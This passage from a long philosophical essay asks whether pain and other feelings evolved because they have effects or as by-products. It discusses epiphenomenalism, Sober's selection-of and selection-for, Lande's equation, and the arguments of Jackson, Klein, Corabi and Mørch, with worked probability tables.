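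*Structural and Functional Characterization of a Novel Scorpion Toxin that Inhibits NaV1.8* summarises experiments, published in 2013, in which Rowe and colleagues worked out part of how this resistance works. The venom causes pain by activating Nav1.7, the channel that the children in Pakistan lacked, and so making nociceptors fire too much. In grasshopper mice, the venom also blocks a second sodium channel, Nav1.8. When the researchers put venom on small sensory neurons from these mice, the neurons stopped passing on electrical signals. In house mice, the venom had no effect on Nav1.8 and made the neurons more active. Grasshopper mice also react much less than house mice when stung by a scorpion or injected with venom.

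This fits well with natural selection. A mouse that can ignore the sting gains a meal that other animals leave alone, and the altered channel helps it do so without making it insensitive to everything else. However, the evidence comes from comparing two living species rather than from watching the trait spread, so it is an inference, though a convincing one, that mice with the trait left more offspring. The altered channel also stops the signal before it reaches the brain. If a sting hurts a grasshopper mouse less, as seems likely, the weaker pain evolved together with the weaker signal.

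### Selection of and selection for

Two traits can spread together even if only one of them helped. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced two terms for this in 1984 and defined them again in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average than those that don't, whatever the reason.

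He illustrated the difference with a child's toy, described in Luque's *From Toys to Games* (2016). The toy has several levels, with holes that get narrower towards the bottom, and contains balls of different sizes and colours. All the smallest balls are green. A child who puts the balls on the top level and shakes the toy will find only green balls at the bottom. There has been selection of green balls but selection for small ones, because colour had no effect on which balls fell through.

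The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that evolutionary theory cannot support this distinction. He thought that if two traits always occur together, nothing makes it true that selection favoured one and not the other, unless a conscious breeder chose it or there are laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replied that facts about causes can also make this true. The holes in the toy stop large balls and let small ones through whether they are green or red, even if nobody ever puts in a small red one. Biologists also have good evidence of selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT in farm pests.

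Luque accepts the distinction but thinks a sieve is a misleading picture of selection, because selection need not eliminate any individuals. He imagines ten healthy birds arriving on an island with plenty of food. One pair digests food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. All the birds leave offspring, but the fast pair's descendants gradually become a larger share of the population. This is selection for fast digestion, even though no birds have been filtered out. Pain could evolve in the same way, without saving an animal's life, if it left the animal a little more time or energy for raising young.

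The distinction reveals an ambiguity in the third step of the selection argument, that selection can shape only what affects survival and reproduction. This is true if "shape" means selection for a trait, but false if it includes selection of a trait, since shaking the toy changes the average colour at the bottom. To conclude that feelings have effects, one has to show that there was selection for them, not just that they evolved.

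### When the feeling follows the nerve

When selection on one trait changes another, biologists call the second change a correlated response. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* gives a formula that pig breeders can use to estimate it. They multiply the change in the trait they are breeding for by the genetic correlation between the two traits, with both changes measured in genetic standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the second trait shifts half as far as the first, and if it is 1, the two shift equally far.

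A fuller version, Lande's equation, allows for selection on both traits at once. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses it to separate direct from indirect changes in flowers. For two traits, the change in the first is:

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

G₁₁ is the genetic variance of the first trait, which measures how much animals differ in it because of their genes. G₁₂ is the genetic covariance, which measures how far the two traits vary together. Each β is a selection gradient, which describes how much a trait affects reproduction when the other trait stays fixed. The first term is the direct response and the second is the correlated response.

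Let the first trait be the pain threshold from the earlier example, and the second be how much a standard burn hurts. Suppose that, by a psychophysical law, the burn hurts one point less for each unit the threshold rises. If thresholds have a total variance of 25 and a heritability of 0.4, their genetic variance is 10. Because of the law, the hurt also has a genetic variance of 10, and the genetic covariance between the two traits is −10. A selection differential of 5 on the threshold corresponds to a total gradient of 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. The table divides that gradient between the nerves and the feeling in three ways.

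| What affects reproduction | Gradient on threshold | Gradient on hurt | Change in threshold | Change in hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the nerves | 0.2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Nerves and feeling equally | 0.1 | −0.1 | +2 | −2 |
| Only the feeling | 0 | −0.2 | +2 | −2 |

In the middle row, for example, the threshold changes by 10 × 0.1 + (−10) × (−0.1) = 2. The average hurt falls by two points in every row, whether or not the hurt has any effects. An epiphenomenalist would choose the first row, and an interactionist might choose either of the others. For a physicalist, the threshold and the hurt may be aspects of a single physical trait, in which case selection can't be divided between them.

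To find out which row was correct, a biologist would need to compare animals with the same nerves but different feelings, just as someone could test the toy by adding a large green ball. None of the genetic cases offers that comparison. The children in Pakistan lost both the signal and the hurt, and in the Inverness patient both body chemistry and feeling changed. These cases are good evidence that pain depends on physical processes that vary and are inherited, and fairly good evidence that those processes affect survival, but they cannot show whether the hurt itself contributes anything. Experiments that compare felt with unfelt processing in the same brain come closer.

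More genetics is unlikely to help, because a psychophysical law would be much stricter than any genetic link. Klein lists two common reasons why traits spread together: their genes may be linked, or one gene may affect both. Linked genes can separate when chromosomes exchange pieces, and a new mutation might affect one trait without the other. But no mutation can change a law of nature, so if such a law ties the hurt to certain brain activity, no animal will ever have that activity without the hurt.

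This lets epiphenomenalists explain how feelings could have evolved as by-products, which gives them an answer to Popper. It is a much weaker answer to James, because he asked why burns hurt instead of feeling pleasant, and the law is one of the equation's assumptions.

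## Could feelings have evolved as by-products that do nothing?

The usual reply to Popper is that evolution often produces useless features. A trait that does nothing for an animal can spread if it comes with another trait that helps. Biologists call such a trait a by-product or a spandrel, an architects' word for the curved surface between arches that support a dome. Anyone who builds a dome on arches also creates spandrels. Epiphenomenalists can say that when brains evolved, feelings came with them in the same way.

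### Broad's bridge and Jackson's bear

The British philosopher C. D. Broad anticipated this reply in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He set out the evolutionary argument by imagining two animals, one with a mind and one without, whose brains are equally complex. If the mind makes no difference to behaviour, both animals have the same chance of leaving descendants, so selection will not favour the one with a mind. Broad answered that such a pair may be impossible. If every brain of a certain complexity inevitably has a mind, selection only has to explain the brain, and there is "no need to invoke natural selection twice over".

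Broad used the example of a bridge to explain how something can be indispensable without being a cause. Nobody builds a bridge without first having a design in mind, but the design may not help to produce the bridge, even though it seems obvious that it does. An event in the engineer's brain might cause both the conscious design and the chain of movements that ends in a bridge. If that brain event cannot happen without the design, there would be no bridge without the design, although the design caused none of the movements.

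Broad added that selection is a "purely negative process" that only removes unfavourable variants and so does not explain the origin of anything. This reply is weaker, because selection need not remove anyone, as with Luque's island birds. Over many generations it can also build up organs that chance alone would hardly ever produce. The point about inevitable consequences does not depend on this reply. Broad was not an epiphenomenalist. He saw no reason to deny that minds act on bodies, but thought the argument from natural selection failed to prove that they do.

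*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson 1982) gives the standard form of the reply that feelings could be by-products. Polar bears have thick, warm coats that help them survive in the Arctic, but the coats are also heavy and slow them down. Bears cannot have the warmth without the weight, and the warmth helps them more than the weight hurts them. Darwin's theory therefore implies only that an evolved trait is either useful or a by-product of something useful. Jackson classed qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the hurtfulness of a pain, as by-products.

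The brain might produce both the hurt of pain and the avoidance that follows, even though many people find it obvious that the hurt causes the avoidance. Jackson compared this impression to watching a Western in which the image of Lee Marvin's fist seems to push the image of John Wayne's head, when the film and the projector produce both images.

Jackson was arguing only that qualia could lack physical effects. He thought they were non-physical because of a separate thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. He thought she would learn something new when she first saw colour. He later decided, in *Postscript on Qualia*, that this argument fails, but the polar bear example does not depend on it.

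### The premise that fails

Mørch regards the third premise of Popper's argument, that useless features do not evolve, as false, and the weight of the bear's coat is a counterexample. Popper himself claimed only that useless features do not evolve by natural selection. Whether the bear refutes this depends on what counts as evolving by natural selection. There was selection of heavy coats, but the selection was for warmth. If selection of a feature is enough, Popper's claim is false. If there must be selection for the feature, the claim is true, but Popper still has to show that there was selection for feelings.

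In 1977 Popper wrote that Darwinists ought to regard the mind as "analogous to a bodily organ" that evolved under the pressure of selection. An epiphenomenalist, who holds that feelings have no physical effects, will reply that feelings are less like a bear's fur than like the fur's weight, which is a by-product of selection for warmth. The theory of natural selection does not settle which comparison is right, so Popper did not show that feelings have effects.

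Biologists still disagree about this. *The function(s) of consciousness revisited* repeats that consciousness cannot be epiphenomenal if evolution is to explain why it exists. By contrast, *A new hypothesis about consciousness* (2018), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, accepts that consciousness evolved but leaves open whether it is a spandrel, or by-product. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) attributes lingering misconceptions about how consciousness evolved partly to adaptationism, roughly the habit of assuming that traits are adaptations.

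### Edelman's two kinds of state

Epiphenomenalists usually say that selection favoured the neural causes of behaviour instead of feelings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The biologist Gerald Edelman gave a detailed version of this answer. He thought consciousness arises when groups of neurons in the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, exchange signals in both directions. He called this activity C′ and the qualia that go with it C. In a 2003 paper, excerpted in the University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009), he wrote that C′ causes both people's actions and later C′ states, and that C states are "informational even if not causal". Closer to Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry* quotes his view that the neural systems underlying consciousness arose because they allow fine discriminations among many signals.

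Edelman's position is hard to classify. He also said that qualia *are* those discriminations. If so, and if the discriminations help an animal survive, qualia help it survive too, which is a physicalist view. But if C merely accompanies C′, the view is epiphenomenalism. Edelman said that C′ "entails" C, a word that fits either reading.

Edelman, Gally and Baars put it more bluntly in a 2011 paper, writing that "consciousness itself is not causal" and that a conscious individual responds to a "causal illusion" (quoted in Conscious Entities, *A unified theory of consciousness*, 2011). It is hard to see how anyone could respond to an illusion that has no effects. They may have meant that the brain responds to its own earlier activity.

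Edelman started from the premise that consciousness arises from interactions between neurons, and inferred that the underlying neural activity (C′) has causal effects while consciousness itself does not. He did not base this inference on evidence about how brains evolved. His account therefore describes how feelings could have evolved without being useful, but gives no evidence that they did.

### When is it fair to call something a by-product?

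In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Zack Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) defend the possibility that consciousness is either a by-product or an accident. Since it would be too easy to call every puzzling trait a by-product, they suggest some conditions for doing so. One of their examples of a by-product is the blind spot in each eye, where the fibres of the optic nerve leave through a hole in the retina. The blind spot has no use, but it results from how the eye is wired. An accident is a trait that spread by luck, for example because a volcanic eruption killed most of the animals without it.

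Their first condition is that a long-lasting by-product cannot have been harmful overall. They imagine a species with useful horns whose white colour attracts predators. If the horns can be another colour, selection will eventually change their colour. If they have to be white, the colour can last only as long as the horns are worth the danger. Second, a by-product should not have both an obvious use and a plausible history of selection for that use. Third, it helps to have some idea of what the trait is a by-product of. For consciousness, they suggest that a law of nature might make any sufficiently complex network of neurons conscious.

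Zack Robinson and his co-authors conclude that consciousness is a "stellar candidate" for a by-product, but the conditions don't establish much. Useful traits also meet the first one. Consciousness meets the second because researchers don't agree on its function, which may only reflect how little they know. The law that would satisfy the third is a guess. Robinson and his co-authors accept that too little is known about how consciousness arises to establish their view. They conclude more firmly that nobody should take the usefulness of consciousness for granted.

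A trait that spreads by luck may never reach everyone, so the accident version also has the strange consequence that some people might have no feelings at all, just as some people do not have brown eyes. The by-product version avoids this if a law ties feelings to a kind of brain activity that everybody has.

### The argument from a fish

Biologists sometimes conclude that an organ is an adaptation before they know what it does. Fish have a row of small sense organs along each side, called the lateral line, each connected to a nerve. *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness* (Nichols and Grantham, 2000) reports that biologists took the lateral line to be an adaptation because it was so intricate and constant, and only later found that it detects currents and moving objects. Building it takes energy, so it should deteriorate if it is useless. It has disappeared in one group of hagfish,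 which spend much of their time buried in clay or silt.

Nichols and Grantham argue that phenomenal consciousness has a similar structure. Brain damage can remove one kind of experience and leave others intact. Some patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field but guess accurately what is there. Others say they can't feel touches on a hand but still guess accurately about them. This suggests that several separate channels carry information into a unified experience. The channels must consist of neural tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain, so the system probably does something useful. When Nichols and Grantham described the structure in abstract terms to several biologists, all of them expected it to be an adaptation.

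The biologists may well have been right about the neural tissue, but that does not show that the feeling is useful. Zack Robinson and his co-authors suggest that the brain could combine the senses unconsciously, with the unified experience as a by-product. Nichols and Grantham had anticipated a similar objection and replied that a critic must first find a separate brain system that does the useful work. But a by-product does not need a separate system. The weight of a polar bear's coat, for example, is a by-product of its thickness, and both are properties of the same coat.

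*Is Phenomenal Consciousness a Complex Structure?* raises doubts about the channels themselves. The evidence from brain damage concerns what patients can and cannot do, and does not establish that the brain contains a structure dedicated to experience. A damaged area may still pass on a signal too weak to become conscious. Or the same tissue may support both reasoning and feeling, in which case selection could have favoured it for reasoning alone.

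Nichols and Grantham also say in a footnote that they are not addressing thoroughgoing epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings do not affect even what people say about them. But anyone who thinks that feelings cause nothing physical must hold this view, because speech is physical. Nichols and Grantham's argument relies heavily on patients' reports, and its main target is a milder position.

### Fear of heights and the marks of adaptation

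Klein thinks epiphenomenalists have underestimated James, who knew about by-products and had ways of recognising them. In 1890 James described fear of heights as an "incidental peculiarity" of the nervous system, like seasickness or a love of music. His reasons were that people differ enormously in how much they fear heights, and that the fear does more obvious harm than good. Human bodies are well suited to climbing, and a climber is better off calm than paralysed by terror.

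By the same standards, the pains and pleasures of vital processes look like adaptations. Klein finds that they are complex, precise and universal, which are three marks of adaptation. To show that biologists still rely on complexity, he cites the pecten, a structure full of blood vessels that projects in front of a bird's retina. Biologists were convinced by its complexity that it was useful long before they could explain its use well.

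Klein's evidence for complexity in feelings comes from Grant Allen, whose book on pleasure and pain James had praised. Allen's long catalogue of pains, published in 1877, includes corns, cramps, gallstones, chapped lips and having one's hair pulled out. Klein focuses on how people rank these pains. Nearly everyone, in any culture, would find passing a gallstone worse than having chapped lips, and breaking a limb worse than losing a hair. This stable ranking is also what Klein means by universality. It is compatible with the large differences in sensitivity that twin studies measure, because two people can rank injuries the same way even if one suffers more from each.

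Klein uses an Australian triggerplant to illustrate precision. When an insect lands on the flower, a column swings up and dabs it with pollen, which works only if the petals and the column have the right sizes and shapes. Klein argues that brain states produce feelings with similar precision. States that register more harm produce worse pain, and the kind of feeling depends on the problem. For example, dehydration makes people want water, and a shortage of sodium makes them crave salt.

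Klein's argument improves on Nichols and Grantham's in one respect. They relied on the complexity of experience at a single moment, which may belong to the brain processes that combine the senses rather than to the experience itself. Klein relies on a pattern across a lifetime of separate pains, and it would be odd to call pains decades apart one simple experience.

### Does the complexity belong to the feeling?

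Klein still has to show that selection favoured the feelings as well as the brain states that cause them. Marks of adaptation, such as precision and universality, are good evidence that selection shaped something, but a trait can have them just because its cause does. When a triggerplant's column swings on a sunny day, its shadow swings at the same moment and at a matching angle. The shadow's movements are as precise and universal as the column's because the plant and the laws of optics produce them, and nobody concludes that selection favoured the shadow.

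Epiphenomenalists can say the same about pain. Selection favoured brains that respond more strongly to a broken leg than to a lost hair, and psychophysical laws turn the stronger response into a worse pain. The laws would be the same for everyone, so the ranking of pains would be too. Klein says it would go against the standards of evolutionary biology to assert *without argument* that anything other than selection produced such precision. That is fair, but an epiphenomenalist can try to provide the argument by showing that the precision is already there in the brain.

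Much then depends on how many laws there are. If gallstones, burns and thirst each needed a separate law, it would be a remarkable coincidence if all the laws linked worse feelings to greater harms. But if a single law connected one kind of brain signal with unpleasantness in general, most of the pattern in Allen's catalogue would follow from how selection had wired that signal.

William Robinson's 2007 defence of epiphenomenalism is closer to the single law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes events in sensory systems from events in a reward system. The sensory events cause particular feelings and help an animal tell things apart when it plans ahead. The reward events make the animal continue or repeat what it is doing, or stop and avoid it. Pleasure is whatever the "continue" events cause in consciousness, and displeasure is whatever the "stop" events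 cause. Animals do better if the two systems work together, so selection aligns the systems, and the feelings they cause align as a result.

This account puts the complexity in the brain, where selection can work on it. It does not obviously explain why the "stop" events cause something that hurts, which was James's question. Klein's marks therefore make it implausible that feelings are by-products that became attached to brain states haphazardly, but they do not rule out a version of epiphenomenalism in which simple laws give feelings the order that selection created in the brain.

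Klein may also overstate the precision of the match when he calls it "spectacular". Allen mostly compares serious injuries with trivial ones, and James's argument requires only the rough match that William Robinson described. A rougher match is also less like the work of a triggerplant.

### A heavy coat still does something

Some of the confusion in this debate arises because biologists and philosophers use the word "epiphenomenon" differently. Dessalles and Zalla (1996), in *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, report that biologists use it for a feature that evolved only because selection favoured something else. Their example is the human chin, which appeared as the face and jaw became smaller. Philosophers would not call the chin an epiphenomenon, because it has physical effects and they use the word only for things that have none.

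Dessalles and Zalla reject the idea that consciousness is a chance by-product, partly because it is so regularly connected with the senses. This regularity is a good reason to think that consciousness isn't a coincidence, but it doesn't count against a by-product that follows from a law, since a law would produce the same regular connection.

The examples of by-products in this debate all do something, except for feelings as epiphenomenalists describe them.

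| By-product | What it comes with | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a polar bear's coat | Warmth | Slows the bear down |
| Blind spot | The route of the optic nerve | Leaves a gap in what the eye detects |
| Pinkish-grey colour of the cortex | Brain tissue | Reflects light |
| Feelings, according to epiphenomenalists | Brain activity | Nothing physical |

Zack Robinson and his co-authors use the colour of the cortex as an example of a by-product. They stress that epiphenomenalists have to treat consciousness as a by-product or an accident, because selection cannot favour something without effects. But someone who treats consciousness as a by-product need not be an epiphenomenalist. A physicalist could believe that pain is a by-product that changes behaviour in ways that make no difference to survival. So even if feelings are by-products, the selection argument's conclusion that they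 have effects could still be true, though it would need other support.

This difference weakens Jackson's analogy. His bear example shows that useless traits can evolve, which is all he needed to answer Popper. But it is not an example of a trait without effects, so it does not make epiphenomenalism any more likely to be true.

The bear analogy also leaves the connection between brain and feeling unexplained. A coat's weight can be worked out from the amount of hair in it, because hair has mass, but nobody can work out in the same way that a certain pattern of neural activity will hurt. Epiphenomenalists have to add a psychophysical law linking the two, and since they hold that the hurt does nothing, it can't have effects that would provide evidence for the law.

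Jackson imagined a critic who calls epiphenomenal qualia an "excrescence" that does nothing and explains nothing, and he replied that this was perfectly true but no objection. He argued that evolution gave humans the understanding they needed to survive, which never had to include an understanding of qualia. This might explain why qualia are mysterious if they exist and do nothing, but the same argument would equally excuse belief in any other undetectable thing.

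Besedin (2016), in *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?*, argues that epiphenomenalists can keep causal closure but isolate their theory from the theory of evolution, a central part of modern biology. Epiphenomenalism is still consistent with evolution, but if it is true, selection could never refine a feeling for what it does or remove one for being a nuisance, as it could with the white horns.

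The most serious objection may concern self-knowledge. A bear's coat affects a scale, but if feelings do nothing, pain never causes anyone to say "it hurts". Critics conclude that such reports are worthless as evidence of pain. Epiphenomenalists reply that the same brain activity causes both the pain and the report, so the report would not have occurred without the pain, and they think that is enough for knowledge.

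This reply assumes that the psychophysical laws are as epiphenomenalists suppose, and in 2006 the philosopher Michael Pauen asked how they could know that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument allows that people know what they are feeling now. But to establish a law, they would also have to remember what they felt before, and if feelings leave no physical traces, their memories could be the same even if those earlier feelings had been different or had never occurred.

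## Why do harmful things hurt, and which view explains it best?

The by-product reply does not answer James's question, because epiphenomenalists still have to explain why the psychophysical laws link pain, rather than pleasure, to the brain activity that pulls a hand off a stove. James assumed that views on which feelings have effects explain this better. Several philosophers now doubt that, including some who reject epiphenomenalism.

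### Corabi's objection

Corabi defended James's argument in 2008, but *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (Corabi, 2014) claims to refute every argument of this kind. James's explanation needs pain to drive animals away and pleasure to draw them closer, but claiming only that feelings have effects leaves open what those effects are.

Interactionism as a general view does not settle which feelings cause which physical events. Natural selection can fit an animal's feelings to the psychophysical laws, but it cannot determine what those laws are. If the laws were reversed, pleasure would make animals withdraw and pain would make them approach. Selection would then favour animals that enjoyed burns, because the enjoyment would make them pull their paws out of the fire, and animals that found eating agonising, because the agony would keep them eating. These animals could leave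 as many offspring as real ones do.

Physicalism has a similar gap, because it is the view that pain is some physical state, which need not be the one that causes avoidance. William Robinson points out that physicalism alone is compatible with arsenic being delicious. Suppose that scientists one day identify pleasantness with a certain kind of brain activity. As far as anyone can tell in advance, that activity might have turned out to be pain, with every neuron working as it does now. People would then approach painful things and thrive. Or the activity might still be pleasantness, but with other parts of the brain arranged so that it caused withdrawal.

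Robinson, an epiphenomenalist, accepts both halves of the objection and thinks they give some reason to doubt that physicalism explains the smooth correlation better than epiphenomenalism does. Mørch agrees that the usual forms of physicalism and interactionism explain it no better, even though she rejects epiphenomenalism. If so, the inequality she attributes to James, that the pattern is more probable if feelings have effects, does not hold for those views.

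### Nine ways to pair feelings with behaviour

To illustrate the objection, suppose pain can accompany avoidance, approach or neither, and so can pleasure, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible assignments. In all nine, selection ensures that animals avoid burns and approach food, but what they feel differs from one assignment to another. In the table, burns stand for harmful things and food for beneficial ones.

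| | Pleasure goes with approach | Pleasure goes with avoidance | Pleasure goes with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pain goes with avoidance** | Burns hurt and food is pleasant | Burns may hurt or please, and food feels neutral | Burns hurt and food feels neutral |
| **Pain goes with approach** | Food may hurt or please, and burns feel neutral | Food hurts and burns are pleasant | Food hurts and burns feel neutral |
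| **Pain goes with neither** | Food is pleasant and burns feel neutral | Burns are pleasant and food feels neutral | Neither burns nor food hurt or please |

Only the top left assignment matches the real world. The table works for all three views, but "goes with" means something different in each. Epiphenomenalists think pain accompanies the brain activity that causes avoidance, physicalists think pain is that brain activity, and interactionists think pain itself causes avoidance.

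If the nine assignments are equally likely, each view gives the match the same probability:

P(match | epiphenomenalism) = P(match | interactionism) = P(match | physicalism) = 1/9

By Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Suppose someone thinks physicalism is three times as likely as epiphenomenalism, then learns that burns hurt and food is pleasant. This evidence has probability 1/9 under both views, so the odds remain 3 × (1/9 ÷ 1/9) = 3.

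A physicalist could propose more specifically that pain is the brain state that causes avoidance and pleasure the one that causes approach. On that hypothesis, the match between feelings and behavior has a probability of 1. But the hypothesis is one of nine versions of physicalism, so it starts with a ninth of the general view's probability, which cancels the gain. An epiphenomenalist can do the same by specifying a law that links each feeling to the corresponding brain state. Mørch adds that such hypotheses explain little, because they need a separate identity or law for each correlation they are supposed to explain.

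The equal weights are an assumption, since nobody knows how to count possible laws of nature. Mørch relies only on the weaker assumption that, by chance, the inverted assignment is as likely as the real one and some of the others have some probability too. The probability of the match is then below one half. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett think the chance is far lower. They suggest that the simplest laws would give every physical state the same experience, such as a buzzing noise.

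Unpleasant feelings are also less likely to match avoidance if the match depends on more laws. If one law covers all unpleasant feelings, as in Robinson's account of the brain's "stop" events, the chance that it links them with avoidance might be 1 in 3. If ten kinds of pain each needed a separate law with the same chance, the probability that all ten would go with avoidance would be 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

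These changes make the match more or less surprising, but they do not favour any view as long as the weights are the same for all three. A view gains only if its supporters have a reason to use different weights. For example, interactionists might insist that pain and pleasure always affect whether an animal approaches or avoids something. That would eliminate the five assignments containing "neither" and raise the probability of the match to 1/4. If epiphenomenalists kept it at 1/9, the match would multiply the odds of interactionism over epiphenomenalism by 2.25.

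Such an advantage would be small, and interactionists are probably not entitled to it. A feeling could affect blinking or digestion without affecting approach or avoidance. An epiphenomenalist could also rule out the same five assignments by proposing that pleasure and pain accompany only the brain systems that control approach and avoidance.

### Can physicalists avoid the problem?

Physicalists can reply that the other eight assignments were never really possible. Water is H₂O, and most philosophers think it could not have been anything else. If pain is a certain brain state, then it could not have been anything else either, so the match had to occur.

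Corabi answers that an inference to the best explanation depends on what someone should expect before knowing the facts. The billionth digit of pi, for example, could not have been different, but someone who has never looked it up should consider all ten digits equally likely. Mørch supports Corabi with the example of a theory on which everything that happens had to happen. If necessity were enough, every event would be strong evidence for this theory, even though it predicts none of them. Dualists could also claim that their psychophysical laws are necessary.

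Another reply is that identities need no explanation. Once people know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why he was. According to Mørch, Robinson responds that identities between feelings and brain states remain puzzling in a way that this one does not. Many physicalists accept that they must explain the difference. They usually say that people have special concepts of their own feelings, which make one state seem like two.

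Cutter and Crummett grant, for the sake of argument, that identities never need explaining. They also agree that if pain is the state that causes avoidance, that identity explains why pain and avoidance go together. But physicalism in general gives no reason to expect that identity rather than another. If physicalists may add the right identity to their view and take credit for predicting the match between pain and avoidance, dualists may do the same with the right law linking physical states to feelings.

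The remaining reply, from analytic functionalists, is that pain is tied to avoidance by definition. They hold that "pain" means, roughly, a state that injuries cause and that makes a creature try to escape. A pain that everyone pursues would then be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. This view makes the match between pain and avoidance almost certain, and Mørch agrees that it is the only general form of physicalism that predicts the match.

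But she thinks it would be odd to use James's argument to support analytic functionalism. If the match were true by definition, it should not puzzle anyone who understands the words. Most physicalists also reject the definition, since people can think of pain as a state that feels like *this*, without thinking about what it does. Saad (2022) adds in *Harmony in a panpsychist world* that even if the definition fits the pains people actually have, one can conceive of other pains with no such link to behaviour. Analytic functionalists would still have to explain why animals do not have those pains instead.

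None of this refutes analytic functionalism, which Mørch concedes her argument assumes to be false. Someone who finds it obvious that a feeling nobody minded could not be pain may reasonably think that the meaning of "pain" answers James's question. But many people will feel that this doesn't address their question, because they were asking about the hurt itself, not whatever plays its role.

For other physicalists, the smooth correlation provides little support. They can still defend their view on separate grounds, most often causal closure.

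### Does pain work because of how it feels?

Mørch thinks the phenomenal powers view escapes Corabi's objection. On this view, pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad, and pleasure makes them pursue it because it feels good, so no separate law has to connect the feeling with the effort. Pain and pleasure have these effects only when no other motive interferes. People who clean a wound put up with pain to prevent worse pain later, and Mørch thinks masochists seek a pleasure that comes with the pain.

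The basic principle of the phenomenal powers view is only that feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. According to Mørch, anyone who knows what pain is like can infer that it causes avoidance, because it is inconceivable that this feeling, by itself, would make someone try to get more of it. That would leave only one of the nine assignments. If the match has a probability of 1 on her view and 1/9 on the others, observing it multiplies the odds in her favour by nine. Someone who had thought epiphenomenalism nine times as likely as phenomenal powers should now think them equally likely.

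To support this claim, Mørch imagines Maya, a woman who was born unable to feel pain and grew up so isolated that she never learned that people avoid it. Maya is then cured and steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once, from this single experience, that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling. By contrast, nobody could tell just from the look and feel of one heavy object that heavy objects fall.

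In a later paper, *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch adds a version in which Maya is so curious about pain that she endures an electric shock until the current stops. She never tries to escape, but Mørch thinks she could still tell that the pain would have made her try if she had been less curious. Mørch intends this version to show that Maya is not simply noticing what she does after the pain begins.

The woman with a faulty SCN9A gene who first felt pain after giving birth was in a situation fairly close to Maya's. But she had spent her life among people who avoid pain and complain about it, so we can't tell from her case what she would have worked out from the feeling alone.

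Mørch admits that the thought experiment shows only what people think Maya could predict. Evolution might have given people an innate expectation that pain leads to avoidance, which would make the prediction seem obvious even if it had no deeper basis. She replies that other innate expectations do not make their alternatives inconceivable. For example, small children seem to expect that objects cannot affect each other at a distance, but people can imagine objects doing so if they try.

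This reply is not decisive, since an expectation about pain might be unusually strong. Mørch gives a better reply, which is that people can easily imagine pain leading to something other than avoidance if they suppose that an outside law determines its effects, and have trouble only when they suppose that the feeling itself does. If the trouble came from a simple mental association between pain and avoidance, it should arise in both cases.

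The philosopher Philip Goff has suggested another explanation, that pursuing pain for its own sake is conceivable but deeply irrational. Mørch answers that people can suppose, at least for the sake of argument, that pain is not bad and gives nobody a reason to avoid it. She thinks supposing this makes it no easier to conceive of pain itself attracting anyone.

Pain asymbolia looks like a direct counterexample. People with this rare condition report pain that doesn't bother them, and they don't try to avoid it. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who thought that ordinary pain has two felt parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation. There are also reports of the reverse, a pure unpleasantness that the person cannot describe any further, which suggests that the two parts are separate. Defenders of the view need evidence about how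 the pain feels that does not depend on how the patient reacts. Otherwise, they could dismiss any pain that fails to cause avoidance as lacking the unpleasant part.

### The gap between trying and moving

A more serious difficulty is that Maya can predict only that people will *try* to avoid pain. Selection acts on what bodies do, so trying to escape a fire helps someone survive only if it moves their muscles. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is hard to conceive of pain having very different effects on the mind, but they find it easy to conceive of it having different physical effects. For example, a pain might put out a candle on the other side of the world, or push particles in the brain in directions that don't help anyone avoid anything.

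Suppose trying to avoid something and trying to approach it could each go with avoidance, approach or neither. The phenomenal powers view would still connect each feeling with the right effort, but there would again be nine ways to connect efforts with movements, so the probability of the match would be back to 1/9.

Mørch suggests that selection may have favoured animals whose efforts succeed. But selection would equally favour an animal that enjoys burns and tries to get closer to the fire, but whose paw always moves away, because it would stay safe even though its efforts always failed. Selection therefore cannot explain why efforts succeed unless something already rules out such animals.

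Mørch also proposes a second basic principle, that efforts tend to succeed, and notes that no rival view explains why they do either. Adding this principle may be justified if the same two principles also explain the effects of anger, joy and other feelings. Mørch thinks they may, but acknowledges that this is less clear for experiences such as seeing a colour, which do not seem to push people to do anything in particular.

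Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, also thinks Mørch's account is incomplete. He defends James's argument but holds that it succeeds only if the self, too, has certain causal powers. This idea is attractive partly because people and animals try to do things, while pains do not. A self that could turn its efforts into movements would supply what Mørch's account lacks.

However, a self with powers does not by itself solve Corabi's problem. Such a self could conceivably pursue whatever feels bad, or its efforts could always backfire. Wright's addition therefore helps only if we have an independent reason to expect selves to act on their feelings as people do. It also requires a self that does something beyond what its feelings do, which many philosophers and scientists would be reluctant to accept.

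If the connection between trying and moving can be established, Mørch's view explains the smooth correlation better than the standard views do. But her way of showing that feelings have effects makes the selection argument's next step, that feelings are physical, harder to defend. Mørch thinks that no property known to physics reveals its effects in the way pain does. If she is right, science could describe everything a painful brain state does without explaining why it does it. She therefore doubts that phenomenal powers are compatible with physicalism, and in *Phenomenal Powers* she concludes that physicalism is probably false.

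### Psychophysical harmony

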